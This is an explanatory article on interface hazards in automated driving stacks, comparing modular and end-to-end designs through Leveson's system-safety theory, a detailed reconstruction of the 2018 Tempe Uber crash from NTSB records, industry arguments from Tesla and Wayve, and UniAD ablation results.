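# Does end-to-end learning remove interface hazards from automated driving systems, or hide them?

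## What is an interface hazard, and what does "end-to-end" mean in driving?

An automated driving system is software that takes over some or all of a human driver's work. It reads cameras and other sensors, decides where the vehicle should go, and steers, brakes and accelerates. This software as a whole is called the driving stack. For more than two decades, most developers built the stack as a chain of separate parts, joined by fixed-format messages and many hand-written rules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) places the decisive turn away from these modular stacks in 2024 and 2025, when, by its account, neural networks that learn the whole task from recorded driving had begun to outperform them. The idea dates back to at least 1988, when a simple network named ALVINN steered from a camera and a laser range finder, according to *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*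 (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers.

Developers usually describe the newer systems as "end-to-end", and some argue that this design removes the dangerous situations that arise at the interfaces between modules. To judge this argument, we need to know what information the modules in a modular stack pass to each other and what they leave out.

### A pedestrian in a modular stack

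Suppose a woman looking at her phone steps off the kerb between two parked vans at dusk, forty metres ahead of the car. The driving stack described below is simplified, and real stacks differ in detail.

The first job is detection. The software receives several camera images, each with millions of pixels, and perhaps a cloud of points from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The detector returns a box with a position, a size and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It discards the image inside the box, including the phone and the angle of her head. It also discards every candidate that scores below some threshold, so half a second earlier, when only her shoulder showed past the van, the later parts of the software may have received nothing about her.

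Classification adds a label from a fixed list. The classifier may assign a probability of 0.6 that she is a pedestrian and 0.3 that she is a cyclist, but a simple message format carries only the most likely label. Every later part of the system then receives the same message whether that label was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than the next one.

Next, the tracker links the box to boxes from earlier frames to form a track, a record of one object over time. From the object's past positions, it calculates a speed and a heading and passes them on as one smoothed estimate, which leaves out the scatter of the raw measurements. In some designs the past positions can be lost too, because the software discards them when the object's label changes. Such a track reset contributed to the fatal crash of a test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

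The predictor receives a labeled moving point and a map, and forecasts the person's path over the next several seconds. Her gaze would be a good clue to whether she will stop, but the predictor doesn't receive it. It may compute a dozen possible paths and pass on only the most likely one or two.

The planner then searches for a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds for the car, that keeps clear of the predicted paths. Planners commonly use hand-written rules. Some of these, called suppression rules, delay or block a hard brake until the danger has lasted for a moment, because a car that brakes for false alarms risks being hit from behind. The planner passes on one trajectory, without the alternatives or the reason for slowing down. Control, the last part, converts the trajectory into a brake command using input that contains no reference to a person.

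A stack like this lets an engineer read each message, record it and compare it with what was really on the road. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that a team can improve or replace one part independently of the others. But somebody must decide in advance what each message contains. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a hand-coded record of an object is likely to keep some details of little use and discard others that may be crucial. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, told the publication that nobody can simply list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

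### Accidents in which nothing breaks

An interface hazard is a dangerous state that arises from how parts exchange or discard information, even though each part works as specified. If a detector is required to find adults at forty metres at dusk and misses one, that is a component failure, not an interface hazard.

An interface hazard can arise even when no component fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that the specification allows the detector to misplace a pedestrian by up to 0.5 metres sideways and the predictor to add up to 0.7 metres of error over two seconds. The planner must keep 1 metre away from the predicted path. All three components can meet their requirements and the car can still hit the pedestrian, because the errors can add up to 1.2 metres. The planner could have steered wider or braked sooner if the messages had included a margin of error, but their format has no field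 for one.

The theory behind this distinction comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) separates component failure accidents from component interaction accidents. Her example of an interaction accident is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. This noise was normal and engineers expected it, but the programmers had been told that such a signal meant touchdown, so the software shut down the engines too early and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

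For Leveson, a part fails only when it does not meet its requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Making parts more reliable therefore does not always prevent accidents, and more reliable legs and software would not have saved the lander. Leveson writes, "Safety is a system property, not a component property". An engineer can test on a bench how reliably a valve opens, but cannot call the valve safe without knowing what happens in the rest of the plant when it does. Similarly, a pedestrian detector's accuracy score measures how often its boxes match the people in a set of test images, but whether the remaining errors are dangerous depends on the predictor and the planner that use the boxes.

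Interface hazards were a problem long before automated driving. In a passage reprinted in *System safety* (2018), a commentary on her work, Leveson traces system safety to defence projects. Engineers on those projects applied the standard techniques to complex new systems and overlooked problems of interface and interaction until losses had occurred. Those techniques took a system apart and studied the pieces. She argues that this works only if each piece behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and if the interactions are simple enough to treat separately.

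### Training the parts together

Chen and colleagues define an end-to-end driving system as a "fully differentiable" program that takes raw sensor data and produces a plan or control commands. This definition depends on how neural networks learn. A network contains many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a formula called the loss measures the network's mistakes as a single number, and an algorithm gradually changes the weights to reduce that number.

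In a modular stack, each learned part has its own loss. The detector's developers train it to draw accurate boxes, while the planner's developers aim for safety and comfort. Joint training puts one loss at the end of the chain. For a recorded clip in which a human driver slowed for the woman with the phone, the model proposes a trajectory, and the loss measures how far it is from what the driver did. The algorithm then works backwards through all the parts and computes a gradient for each weight, which shows whether a small change to that weight would have brought the proposal closer.

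The arithmetic is the chain rule of calculus. Let *A* stand for the output of the part that finds objects, *B* for the forecast computed from *A*, and *C* for the trajectory computed from *B*. The effect on the loss *L* of a weight *w* in the first part is then

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂C × ∂C/∂B × ∂B/∂A × ∂A/∂w

When the last part of the chain brakes late, training therefore corrects the first part. If the angle of a pedestrian's head helps predict when drivers slow down, training pushes the first part to keep that information.

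A single zero in the product stops the correction, and a hard label produces a zero because a tiny change to a weight almost never turns "pedestrian" into "cyclist". The parts of a jointly trained model therefore pass each other features, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. Understanding AI gives the example of a list in which some numbers reflect the position of a pedestrian's head, arms and legs, although no programmer set numbers aside for this. Developers often add terms to the loss, for instance to make the model draw boxes as well. Nebot and Berrio Perez also describe a common later phase of training in which the model is rewarded for driving safely and smoothly instead of for driving like a human.

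### The range of designs

Joint training says little about the shape of the model. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, distinguish a monolithic model, which merges perception, planning and control into one network, from a modular end-to-end model, which keeps recognisable parts and trains them jointly. With the older stack at one end and an added safety checker at the other, the range looks like this:

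| Design | What crosses the joins | What developers train together |
|---|---|---|
| Modular stack | Defined messages: boxes, labels, tracks, predicted paths | Nothing; each part has its own target or its own rules |
| Modular end-to-end model | Learned features, often with readable outputs beside them | All parts |
| Monolithic model | The model has no designed joins inside | The whole model |
| Jointly trained model with a safety checker | A proposed trajectory, which the checker accepts, rejects or replaces | The model; the checker is a separate component |

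The rows overlap, since a developer can put a safety checker around either a monolithic or a modular model. The modular end-to-end model is also harder to classify than the table suggests. Kou and colleagues write that explicit interfaces connect its parts, while Chen and colleagues write that the parts pass on feature representations. An engineer can find the connection between two parts on a diagram and still not know what a given number passed between them means. Some developers therefore have the model produce intermediate outputs that people can read, such as object boxes or a lane map. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), for example, describes the use of both learned features and structured objects.

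Companies now use "end-to-end" for different designs. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, cited by Understanding AI, uses the term for a training strategy rather than an architecture.

### Two claims about the joins

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the AI team at Tesla, is a prominent advocate of the case for removal. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) called the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and argued that it can lose critical information and that engineers find it very hard to carry uncertainty across it. In a talk about seven months later, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) granted that module boundaries are convenient for developers but called them "artificial bottlenecks" for a system whose tasks are tightly coupled. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that parts with separate objectives may not serve the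 final driving task, and that their errors can compound along the chain. On this view, an end-to-end system has no message between perception and planning that could be faulty and cause a crash. The woman's gaze, the runner-up label and the scatter in her measured position would all stay available until the last decision, and no planner would apply a fixed margin of 1 metre in ignorance of earlier errors.

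Critics reply that noticing, forecasting and choosing still happen inside the network, and that these stages can still combine badly. A learned feature can omit the woman's gaze just as a message format can, and then no one can identify what was left out. Safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and a trained network offers little of it. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists the difficulty of tracing errors to their source among the main weaknesses of end-to-end designs. Kou and colleagues raise the objection for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe commands and their causes instead of broken parts. They argue that analysts who treat the whole model as one controller miss hazards in its layers.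 A deeper disagreement concerns coupling. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson credit the safety of air traffic control to its division into sectors with few, carefully controlled handovers, so in their view Elluswamy's bottleneck is a safeguard.

Tesla and Waymo run competing robotaxi services, so neither company's claims are strong evidence. Waymo trains its own model jointly, and Waymo (2026) warns only against the "pure" version of end-to-end learning, in which pixels go in and steering commands come out, which it says risks "black box failures".

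The definition of an interface hazard applies to parts that work as specified. Leveson observes that there can be no failure where there are no requirements, stated or assumed, and nobody writes requirements for the inner layers of a monolithic model. Read literally, the definition therefore rules out interface hazards inside such a model, which would settle the question in favour of removal without making pedestrians any safer. It is more useful to compare dangerous behaviours. If a modular stack brakes too late because it drops or distorts information, we can ask what happens to that late braking under joint training.

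Joint training may remove the hazard, in which case the model brakes in time where the modular stack did not, and tests that vary the critical information should show this. The hazard may instead remain but be harder to find, so that the car brakes late under some combination of conditions and engineers have no message to inspect afterwards. Or it may move to another interface, such as the one between the model and a safety checker, or between the car and a human supervisor who has to take over within a second or two. The outcome may differ from hazard to hazard. Joint training could supply the missing margin of error in the woman's position but leave in place a checker that rejects the swerve that would have saved her.

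## How did a track reset and a braking delay combine in the Tempe crash?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its driving stack hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The stack was driving, and one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The crash is probably the best-documented case of an interface hazard in automated driving, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the stack's internal records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the stack detected, predicted and planned in the last six seconds, sometimes at intervals of a tenth of a second.

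Radar first detected Herzberg in good time, 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead, and the stack registered an object there until the car hit her. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, but that category covers faults such as a dead sensor or a data-recording problem, not wrong labels. The stack's labels for Herzberg were wrong throughout.

### Six seconds of changing labels

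The table follows the NTSB's timeline. "Other" was the stack's label for an unknown object, and "static" means the stack predicted that the object would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
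| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; braking delay begins |
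| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alarm sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed a little before the impact because the stack had planned a right turn at the next junction, not because of Herzberg. The operator first touched the brake 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### Why the predicted path stayed wrong

To predict where an object would go, Uber's software used the object's track and a goal, meaning the typical intention that the software attached to a label. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along that lane.

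Each change of label reset the object's track, so the predictor had only the object's goal to forecast where it would go next. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the predictor treated it as stationary, and the planner ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The predictor could still forecast a crossing from their measured speed, but only while they were still labeled as pedestrians.

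Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left towards the kerb on its right. Her last few positions would have shown this sideways movement, but the stack discarded them each time it changed her label. When it labelled her "other", it predicted that she would stand still. When it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle, it made the same prediction at first. Once that label had lasted a moment, it predicted that she would travel up the next lane, and none of these predicted paths crossed the car's.

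The same error led to the plan the stack made 1.5 seconds before impact. The stack had just relabelled the pedestrian as "other", so it treated her as a fixed obstacle at the edge of the lane and planned to pass to the right of her, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

The NTSB does not say why Uber's engineers chose to discard the history. One plausible reason is that a change of label can mean the tracker has confused two objects, and a new object should not inherit an old one's speed. Uber may also have had reason to expect labels to settle quickly. The danger came from combining this rule, which does little harm when labels seldom change, with a classifier that often changed its output. Those changes would have done little harm if the predictor had kept the object's past positions.

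The timeline also suggests that the track reset does not fully explain the crash. The table records only changes, and it shows none between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact. The stack therefore kept the label "bicycle" for that second and could build up a track again, but it kept predicting that she would follow the left lane. The NTSB does not report how much weight the predictor gave to an object's track compared with its goal, but a second of sideways movement apparently did not outweigh the assumption that bicycles follow lanes. Fixing the reset without changing the goals might not have prevented the crash.

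The classifier classified Herzberg, who was on foot, as a vehicle. That was a component failure if Uber required it to recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks, but the published record is unclear on whether Uber did. In one passage, the NTSB writes that the stack never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* similarly reported that the stack could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks. But elsewhere the NTSB describes how the stack handled people it had labelled as pedestrians away from crosswalks.

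The wrong label alone need not have caused a collision, because a car should avoid a vehicle or bicycle moving into its lane just as it should avoid a person. The stack had Herzberg's position throughout, but between the classifier and the predictor it lost the information that she was moving across the road. That loss fits the definition of an interface hazard, because the predictor was working as designed when it discarded her tracking history.

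### The one-second delay

Uber had also limited its stack's braking to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 g, although Tempe police calculated that the car could average 0.92 g on that stretch of road. It limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³) too. A low jerk limit makes the ride smoother but makes the brakes come on more slowly.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car would have to exceed either of these limits to prevent a collision. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, the stack then began "action suppression", a one-second period in which it held back any planned braking. During this second, it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, and the operator had a chance to take over.

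Uber said it suppressed braking to keep false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres, which is the usual reason for such a rule. This concern was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not say how many of these, if any, followed unnecessary braking.

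After the one-second delay, the stack braked as hard as the two limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm for the operator and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking at 7 m/s² to make the impact less severe. The NTSB gives no separate reason for this choice, but it fits the rest of the design, which relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency and treated hard braking by the software as a risk in itself.

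The delay began only if the car could not avoid the collision within the limits. A second later, the car was closer, so an object still in the way would be harder to avoid. The stack could therefore brake hard after the delay only if the situation had eased, for instance because the object had moved aside or a new path had opened. If the hazard was real and stayed in place, the car did no emergency braking for one second and then slowed gradually.

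The operator received no warning when the delay began. IEEE Spectrum reported that the stack alerted her then, but the NTSB's final report states that it did not, and the timeline shows the first alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. The agency's earlier account, as summarized in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, was less specific and said that, according to Uber, emergency braking was not enabled at all under computer control.

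### Was there room to stop?

The recorded speeds make it possible to check how much each rule mattered. Suppose that the stack had predicted Herzberg's path correctly 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres per second. Under the jerk limit, the deceleration takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to its maximum. In that time the car travels

19.9 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 = 25.6 metres

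and slows to 15.0 metres per second. At a constant 7 m/s² it then needs another

15.0² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.1 metres

to come to a stop, which makes about 42 metres in total.

The car was between 48 and 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash. It could have stopped with at least 6 metres to spare while braking within Uber's limits, so the stack would not have treated the situation as an emergency or delayed its braking. The car passed the 42-metre point between 2.2 and 2.3 seconds before impact. A correct prediction at 2.6 seconds would therefore have been early enough by only 0.3 or 0.4 seconds, assuming the software and brakes responded instantly. However, the car did not strictly have to stop, because slowing down would have given Herzberg more time to walk clear.

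When the stack recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph. It needed about 40 metres to stop within its braking limits but had only 20 to 22 metres. Deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², so it would not have reached that level before the car hit her.

The same method gives a rough estimate of how much the delay raised the impact speed. If the stack had started to brake at 1.2 seconds, under the same jerk limit, the car would have hit Herzberg at between 31 and 37 mph, depending on how firmly it was already slowing for the turn. The actual speed was 39 mph. The late prediction had already made the collision unavoidable for the stack, and the delay then used up nearly all the time in which the stack could still have reduced the harm.

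"Unavoidable" here means unavoidable within Uber's limits on braking. At the average deceleration of 0.92 g that police calculated, a car travelling at 43.2 mph stops in about 21 metres, which is roughly the distance that remained. The car could therefore brake much harder than the stack allowed. The figure doesn't establish that a full stop was possible from 1.2 seconds before impact, because it leaves out the time brakes need to reach full force.

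### The brakes that Uber switched off

The XC90 came with Volvo's City Safety system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of an imminent collision, and then brake automatically. It worked when a person was driving, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own automated driving system was in control.

Both companies gave the NTSB two reasons for not running Uber's stack and Volvo's City Safety at the same time. First, Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. Second, Volvo had not designed the brake module, which carries out braking commands, to decide which command should take priority if both systems sent one. For example, the stack might command gentle braking to follow a planned path while City Safety commanded full braking. Each command might be correct by the rules of the system that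 sent it, but the module would have no rule for choosing between them.

The conflict between the two systems is another interface hazard, and Uber dealt with it by removing one of them. The remaining system was weaker in some respects, since it braked less hard and only when braking would prevent a crash. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing what it could do. Joint training would not have resolved the conflict, because it was between the whole driving stack and a separate system built by another company.

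Volvo later simulated how its City Safety system would have responded. It varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle to create 20 scenarios, and assumed that the driver did nothing. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 scenarios, the car slowed enough for her to pass in front of it. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

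Volvo's system would have acted only 0.2 seconds before Uber's stack declared an emergency, so most of the difference in outcome came from what each system did after it recognised the danger.

The result warrants some caution because Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The NTSB also gives 43 mph as the top speed for the pedestrian function, and at 1.4 seconds the car was travelling slightly faster than that. But independent evidence supports the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with the same model, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

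### The operator and the company

Uber also relied on its operator to prevent a crash. She was expected to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and intervene in an emergency. But she was streaming a television programme on her phone, which she had placed by the centre console. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

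The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Street lights lit the road, and in a police reconstruction four days later, an officer at the wheel could see a person with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The agency therefore named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

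The operator's inattention was a foreseeable result of how Uber ran its tests. People monitor automated systems badly, and they get worse at noticing failures as the systems become more reliable. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to a single operator so that it could run more vehicles. Supervisors could have checked on her through a cabin-facing camera, but they rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, with no experience in safety management. According to IEEE Spectrum, when investigators asked for records of phone checks, Uber could not supply any showing whether or when it had performed them.

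Visual Expert, a website on human factors, disputes the NTSB's ranking of these causes, calling the conclusions "highly surprising" given that the agency itself accepted how poorly people supervise automation. Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight methods of accident analysis to the Tempe crash, including one based on Leveson's theory. He argues that methods which arrange events in a simple sequence tend to look for faulty components and emphasise human error. An analyst looking for a broken part in Uber's stack would have found none in the log and might have turned straight to the operator's phone use.

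For interface hazards, how the operator and the software depended on each other matters more than the ranking. The delay made sense only if the operator was ready to act within one second. The software couldn't check whether she was, and it didn't tell her when the second began. Uber's engineers relied on her as the last safeguard, but the company hardly supervised her.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, at no more than 25 mph, and by the time of the NTSB report it was confining its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. It also rewrote the rules described above:

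| At the time of the crash | After the changes |
|---|---|
| The predictor ignores past positions when a label changes | The predictor uses all past positions, whatever the label |
| Pedestrians away from a crosswalk have no goal | They may have the goal of crossing the road |
| Braking waits for one second in an emergency | Braking does not wait |
| The stack brakes hard only if this prevents a collision | The stack also brakes hard to reduce the force of an impact |
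| Jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | Jerk limit of 20 m/s³ |
| City Safety is off while the stack drives | City Safety stays on; which system takes priority depends on the circumstances |

The new jerk limit lets deceleration build up to 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4, which cuts the stopping distance at 43.2 mph from about 40 metres to about 30. If the car had used the new braking rules but still recognised the hazard only 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit Herzberg, but at around 25 mph instead of 39.

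To keep City Safety on, Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands. It removed the one-second delay in stages, first shortening it and testing the effect, and reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Uber's cars were by then driving at 25 mph or less, and the delay was originally used in cars that drove at up to 45 mph.

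At the NTSB's request, Uber discussed how these changes might have affected the crash, and simulated it with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at about 88 metres, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. This result comes from Uber's own simulation, and we can't tell from it which repair mattered most, because the new software labelled Herzberg correctly, kept her past positions and allowed for a crossing away from a crosswalk, all in the same run.

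Uber was able to make all these repairs without joint training because people could read the stack's rules. An investigator could ask what the stack did when a label changed, an engineer could answer, and someone could then replace that rule and rerun the crash. If a jointly trained model learned to give too little weight to a pedestrian's sideways movement, engineers would have no such rule to replace.

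The rules in Uber's software were readable, but this did not protect Herzberg because nobody at the company had worked out in time how they would combine. Before the crash, Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians who crossed away from crosswalks, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for it. Yet the predictor Uber had written did not assign Herzberg the goal of crossing the road.

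## What does joint training remove, and do experiments show the benefit?

Uber's engineers fixed their stack one rule at a time, after learning from a fatal crash which rules to change. Advocates of joint training doubt that engineers can find the other faulty rules in time. They want the stack to learn from recorded driving what information to keep, what to forecast and when to brake, so that people write fewer rules.

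### The arguments of Tesla and Wayve

Tesla used a modular stack for years, partly because it was easier to debug, as Elluswamy said in his 2025 talk. The first reason he gave for abandoning it was that engineers found it very hard to express in code what people want from a driver, which has little to do with messages lost between modules. For example, a car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the best choice depends on the speed and the situation.

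One of his examples was a large puddle on a two-way road. A conventional planner compares trajectories by adding up penalties, so an engineer has to set one for driving through water and another for entering the oncoming lane. If the second penalty is high, the car always drives through the puddle. If it is low, the car may enter the oncoming lane on a blind bend. The engineer could make the penalty depend on how far ahead the road is visible, but then perception has to send that distance to the planner, and the message format may have no field for it. The difficulty of writing down values is therefore also an interface problem, because a planner can use only what its input contains.

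In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy called such choices "mini-trolley problems" and claimed that a model trained on human driving learns human values. But the model learns what the recorded drivers did, including any bad habits that remain in the clips Tesla selects.

Elluswamy also showed a motorway scene in which a car ahead spun out of control, hit the barrier and bounced back. The Tesla began to brake, at roughly 4 m/s², before the other car reached the barrier. A predictor that received only the car's position and velocity might have mistaken the same movement for a lane change. He added that the response time of software with many branches varies, whereas a single network takes nearly the same time on every cycle. Timing matters for interface hazards because a correct message can be as dangerous as a wrong one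 if it arrives late.

These scenes illustrate the argument but are weak evidence for it. Tesla chose them, and Elluswamy did not report how often the model gets such scenes wrong or how a modular stack would have handled them.

Wayve, a London company that licenses its driving model to carmakers, makes a related argument about rare events. In Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report, its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, says that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in situations that are hard to predict. He argues that human drivers stay safe in these situations because uncertainty makes them more cautious. Wayve's model maps safe paths through the traffic itself instead of following rules prepared for each kind of emergency.

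However, an event too rare for a programmer to foresee is probably rare in the training data as well. Badrinarayanan's comparison with human drivers holds only if the model can recognize unfamiliar situations and slows down in them. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end models should be faster to develop and deploy, but that he would not call either technology safer.

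### From a label to a learned track

UniAD, a research model introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), shows how a jointly trained model can connect its parts without fixed labels. It is a modular end-to-end model, with recognisable parts for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning. These parts are connected by "queries". Each query is a list of learned numbers that represents one object or one piece of road.

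When a pedestrian first comes into view, a query picks up the relevant features from the camera images. In each later frame, the model uses the same query to find her again and combines the new features with the stored ones, until she has been out of sight for some time. The model can also produce a box and a label for her, but the design doesn't discard the query when the label changes. The forecasting part receives the query itself, so it can use signs that she might be a cyclist even if "pedestrian" is the more likely label.

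Whether the query carries such signs depends on training. Training the tracker to reduce planning errors can make it keep information about a person's sideways movement, even if no engineer has noticed that this information was missing. But this happens only if the training clips show people drifting towards the road and drivers reacting to them.

A learned track can also break. Hu and colleagues counted how often each tracker they compared gave a new identity to an object it was already following. UniAD did so 906 times, compared with 936 for a conventional tracker that links separate detections and 3,822 for MUTR3D, an earlier learned tracker. After an identity switch, the new query starts without the old one's history, much as Uber's predictor did after a track reset. UniAD removes the rule that ties the history to the label, but it switched identities about as often as the conventional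 tracker.

### A label that flips between frames

An example with invented figures shows the harm a track reset can do. Someone on a kick scooter is crossing the road towards the car's lane at 1.4 metres per second. The classifier assigns probabilities of 0.45 to pedestrian, 0.40 to cyclist and 0.15 to other. In the next frame the light on the scooter changes slightly, and the first two probabilities become 0.40 and 0.45. That small change switches the top label from pedestrian to cyclist, and the label keeps switching every two or three frames.

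The stack takes ten frames per second and measures each sideways position with a typical error of 0.2 metres. The difference between two positions has a typical error of √2 × 0.2 = 0.28 metres. If the positions are 0.2 seconds apart, the error in the calculated speed is 0.28 ÷ 0.2 = 1.4 metres per second, as large as the speed itself. If they are one second apart, the error is only 0.28 metres per second. A tracker that starts again at every flip therefore never gets a usable speed.

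Now suppose the predictor estimates the chance that the object will enter the car's lane within two seconds. Without a usable speed, it assumes 0.30 for a pedestrian, 0.05 for a cyclist and 0.02 for anything else. If it has seen a second of steady sideways movement, it assumes 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. A predictor that receives the beliefs can weight these values. With the full history, the first frame gives

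0.45 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.76

and the four possible designs compare as follows:

| What the predictor receives | "Pedestrian" on top | "Cyclist" on top |
|---|---|---|
| Top label only, track reset at each flip | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| All beliefs, track reset at each flip | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Top label only, full motion history | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| All beliefs, full motion history | 0.76 | 0.75 |

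If the planner brakes when the forecast reaches 0.5, the stack in the first row never brakes. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would make the stack request braking in some frames but not in others, and a suppression rule that requires the danger to persist would block each request. With all beliefs and the full history, the forecast stays near 0.75 and the car brakes.

Passing the class probabilities without the object's history steadies the forecast but leaves it far too low. Keeping the history matters more here, and Uber started doing so after the Tempe crash by changing one rule. A modular stack could also pass the probabilities, by sending three numbers instead of one label, and its predictor could calculate the same weighted average.

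This becomes harder in traffic, which helps explain why Elluswamy finds it difficult to carry uncertainty through a whole stack. If ten road users each have three possible labels, and the behaviour of each depends on the others, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of labels. A modular stack has to ignore most of them, and a person has to decide which. A jointly trained model learns its own shortcut. That shortcut may be better, but the example can't show this, because any benefit in the table comes from what the message contains, not from how the parts were trained.

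### UniAD's ablations

Hu and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system and measures the effect. They trained a dozen versions of UniAD on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and tested them in an open loop, where the model receives the recording and outputs a trajectory but never drives. They measured how far each trajectory was from the human driver's path and how often it would have hit another road user.

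| Version | Average distance from the human's path (m) | Average collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks share image features, but the other parts do not feed the planner | 1.154 | 0.941 |
| Planning alone, with no intermediate tasks | 1.131 | 0.773 |
| Planning with tracking, mapping and motion forecasts | 1.014 | 0.717 |
| All parts connected, including a forecast of occupied space | 1.004 | 0.430 |

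The full model's collision rate was less than half that of the version with unconnected tasks and 44 per cent below that of the planner trained alone. The table supports modular end-to-end models over monolithic ones. It does not compare joint with separate training, because Hu and colleagues did not include a version with separately trained parts connected by boxes and labels.

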